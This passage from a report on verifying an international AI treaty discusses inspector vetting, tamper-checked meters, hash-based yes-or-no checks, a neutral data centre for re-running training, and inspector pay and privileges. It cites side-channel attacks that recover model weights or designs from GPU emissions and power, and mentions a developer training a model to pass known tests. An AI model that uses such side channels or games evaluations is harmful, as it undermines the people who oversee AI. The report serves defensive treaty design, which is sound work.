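Floor plans are also sensitive. The design checks that Baker and colleagues propose would help inspectors find hidden rooms, but the plans would also show them the power and cooling systems. IAEA safeguards agreements offer a sensible compromise by letting a state keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors can read them.

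### Inspectors and equipment that the host can check

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* let governments object to individual inspectors long before a visit. The treaty's organisation sends each member the names, nationalities and ranks of its proposed inspectors. The member has 30 days to reject anyone, with or without a reason, and silence counts as acceptance. It can still object later, but the objection takes 30 days to take effect. Once it has been notified of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from the team.

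If a member rejects so many people that inspections become difficult, the Director-General refers the matter to the executive council. An AI treaty could copy these rules to prevent a host from rejecting every candidate with no deadline, as MIRI's book version allows.

The organisation supplies the equipment, and the host checks it on arrival and can turn away anything that doesn't match the approved description. During the inspection, the host's staff normally take the photographs and samples that inspectors ask for. Each side keeps a copy of every photograph, and the host can keep part of every sample. The organisation analyses samples on site where possible.

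The host has good reason to examine any instrument that goes near an AI chip, because even a meter meant to protect secrets could be used to steal them if it contained a hidden antenna. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used sensors close to a GPU to recover a model's parameters from the part of the chip that does most AI calculations. They also found that a GPU's electromagnetic signals leaked information that could be picked up 100 centimetres away, through glass.

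Harack and colleagues point out that if each side examines a device separately, whoever has it last could tamper with it. They suggest a shared facility where both sides test it together. Random selection would also help. If inspectors bring 20 identical meters, the host can choose 19 at random to take apart and install the last one while both sides watch. A single bugged meter would then have only a 5% chance of being installed. This works only if the host can recognise a bug, so the meters should be simple.

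### Answers instead of data

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that keeps confidential data in the monitored building, so inspectors can't take it away and leak it. Even encrypted copies may not leave, which is a reasonable precaution because a rival could store one until it found a way to read it. The inspecting state receives only hashes, as with the network tap. An isolated computer system checks the data behind a random sample of these hashes and reports the result in an agreed format. The whole system is meant to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

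A hash can reveal data that are easy to guess. If an operator sent the hash of its chip count, a rival could hash every number up to a million in a few seconds and find the match. The operator can prevent this by appending a long random number to the data before hashing it, and revealing that number only if the inspectors select the item.

An inspection usually protects secrets best when it gives only a yes-or-no answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a host limit the analysis of a sample to checking whether certain listed chemicals are present. Inspectors under the INF Treaty also used a narrow test. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), their radiation detectors measured neutrons to tell one type of missile from another, with little disruption to the site.

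Researchers who study warhead inspections have developed "information barriers", which take detailed measurements but show the inspector only whether to accept or reject the warhead. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that a full spectrum, which some related methods record, contains so much information that it is hard to prove none of it is secret. The paper proposes recording only simple neutron counts instead. By the same reasoning, a data centre's operator should prefer a meter that takes two readings a second to one that takes 10 million and is supposed to discard most of them.

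Inspectors can also learn a lot by asking many yes-or-no questions. With 20 well-chosen questions about whether a site has more than a certain number of chips, they can find the exact number among a million possibilities. An agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors can ask them.

The timing of inspection results can also reveal secrets. If inspectors issue a certificate after each training run, a rival can work out how often the developer trains. Inspectors could avoid this by issuing one certificate every month, whether or not a run has taken place.

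### A data centre that both sides have checked

Researchers at Oxford and other institutions have proposed a neutral data centre for the most sensitive checks. It could be much smaller than the sites it checks. Harack and colleagues describe a process that works like this:

1. Hardware at the developer's own data centre records hashes of the code, data and results during training, and both sides receive them.
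2. The developer later sends the original data to the neutral centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there recalculate the hashes to confirm that the data are genuine.
4. The inspecting state supplies its tests, which may also be secret. A test for knowledge of biological weapons could itself contain dangerous information, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass.
5. The computers run a program that both sides have examined, and release only the agreed result.
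6. The computers erase the data in a way that both sides can verify.

The building would preferably be in a country that isn't closely allied with either side. Both sides would check the hardware, the staff and the physical security. Each might also keep the right to erase or destroy every memory device in the building without asking the other, in case of an attack. A side that was cheating could use this right to stop a test that might expose it, but if the developer has to keep the originals, the inspectors can demand them again. An agreement should treat repeated wiping as a refusal of inspection.

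For the greatest security, the centre might have no network connection, so someone would have to carry the data in on drives. Checking 300 segments of a training run for a model with a trillion weights would need up to 16 terabytes for each segment's starting point, or 4.8 petabytes in total, which would fill 160 drives of 30 terabytes each. Results are much easier to get out, and Harack and colleagues suggest signalling them with flags visible from far outside.

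The computers themselves would be affordable. As calculated earlier, 1,000 H100s could re-run 3% of a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine days, or do around 40 such checks a year. At the hardware prices in Rahman's study of distributed training, that much hardware would cost $50 million to $60 million. But the centre would need more than one type of chip, because different chips give slightly different results. If a Chinese developer trained on Huawei chips, the United States would have to accept Huawei chips in the neutral centre.

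The developer's data centre would need reliable hardware to record the hashes. One option is confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from whoever controls the machine and is already available on some AI chips. Ansari cites an earlier finding that it didn't yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested adding support for them. MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

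The other option is to record the hashes with devices on the network. Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce such off-chip hardware in as little as several months, but nobody has yet built the device that Cankaya and colleagues designed.

Developers could start building a neutral centre now, but security is still the main obstacle. To check the last segments of a training run, the centre would have to hold an almost finished copy of the model, and anyone who broke in could steal it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks industry alone is unlikely to provide the protection that states demand in arms control.

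Armed forces may also want to hide where their computers are. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides inspect a data centre in a shipping container, which the owner then moves to a secret location. The container would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it or broken the rules. But the inspecting state might find it by causing a small earthquake and timing when the container's sensors picked up the tremor. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder, and Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative.

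### What a rival learns from three checks

If a rival's inspectors count 10,000 H100s in a hall, they can work out that the hall could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. They could learn almost as much from satellite images of the cooling equipment, and the count reveals nothing about the developer's models. Repeated counts would show how fast the site was growing and how often chips failed.

The more equipment an inventory lists, the more it reveals about the site. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests confidential inventories that cover memory, storage, networking and cooling as well as chips. Details of the networking equipment would help a rival estimate how large a job the site could run, and details of the cooling equipment might suggest ways to sabotage it. If an agreement limits only chips, the inventory should probably list only chips.

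A power trace shows when the chips were working. If the building's meter shows the power pattern of training for 20 days, a rival can estimate that the run used about 7×10²⁴ FLOP. The rival can also see how often the run stopped, and perhaps guess when the developer will release the model.

Detailed readings from individual chips can also reveal a model's design. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used GPU power and temperature to identify the family of a language model or similar model with more than 89% accuracy on average, and its design settings with 100% accuracy. The models had already been trained, so the results may not apply equally to a training run.

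The re-run of a training segment needs the most sensitive data of all. Inspectors who did it openly would see the weights, the code and some of the training data. If the segment came from near the end of the run, they would practically have the finished model. But inside the neutral data centre, the same check can give the rival less information than a power trace:

| Check | Most revealing version | Safer version | What the safer version still reveals |
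|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | A full list of the site's equipment | Whether a random sample of chips matches a list kept on site | Roughly how large the site is |
| Power trace | Rapid readings from each chip | An alarm when undeclared work appears | When something unusual happened |
| Re-run of training | Weights, code and data | One pass or fail for the whole sample | Whether the declared training passed |

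The safer versions also make it harder for inspectors to investigate a problem. A re-run could fail because of cheating, a faulty drive or a bad tolerance, and inspectors who see only "fail" can't tell which. The two sides would need to agree in advance on what extra information inspectors get after a failure. Otherwise they would have to negotiate this during an accusation, when the inspected state is least likely to agree to disclose more.

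### Who the inspectors would be

An experienced AI engineer would probably have to take a large pay cut to become an inspector. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn up to $3 million a year. Even an engineer earning $500,000 would lose $370,000 a year by taking the best-paid inspector's job, which pays $130,000. Over seven years, the longest an inspector can stay at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the loss would be about $2.6 million. That organisation already loses experienced staff because of the seven-year limit.

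Most inspectors wouldn't need this kind of experience. Technicians can count chips and check seals and cables. A smaller group would have to understand training code and design tests that are hard to cheat. Paying 50 of these people $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, about as much as the chips for the neutral data centre. Governments could afford this, though they might find it awkward to justify paying an inspector more than the head of the agency.

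Many of the best inspectors would come from the companies under inspection. They would know where a developer could hide a training run, but they might also own shares in their old employer or hope to return to it. A competitor could later hire them for what they had seen. Harack and colleagues suggest that reviewers of sensitive data could be banned from working for any state or major AI company for several years afterwards. To make such restrictions easier to bear, they suggest giving reviewers the most sensitive work early in their term, so that they can do useful but less sensitive reviews while their travel is restricted. Few engineers would accept a long ban unless the inspectorate kept paying them.

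The inspectors' nationality is another difficulty. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans inspectors from either side of a dispute. In a dispute between the United States and China, that rule would exclude most of the people who have trained a frontier model. Mixed teams, whose members watch each other, would keep that expertise. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends people from diverse backgrounds for the same purpose.

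An AI treaty would also need to give inspectors narrower legal privileges than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The Convention gives inspectors a diplomat's protection from arrest, protects their papers and lets them send coded messages to headquarters. An inspector with these privileges could carry out a model with a trillion weights on a pocket-sized drive. Under an AI treaty, inspectors could keep their protection from arrest but leave phones and drives outside and agree to a search on the way out.

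In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues recommend starting with direct government oversight of AI laboratories while preparing an international system. This would let inspectors gain experience before a treaty exists, although a rival government might distrust inspectors who had learned the job working for another country.

AI could eventually do some of the inspection work, an option Scher and Thiergart consider under-explored. A model could read a developer's records, give a yes-or-no answer and then be deleted. This would avoid inspectors' high salaries and the risk that they remember secrets. But both governments would have to trust the model, which would probably come from one of the companies under inspection.
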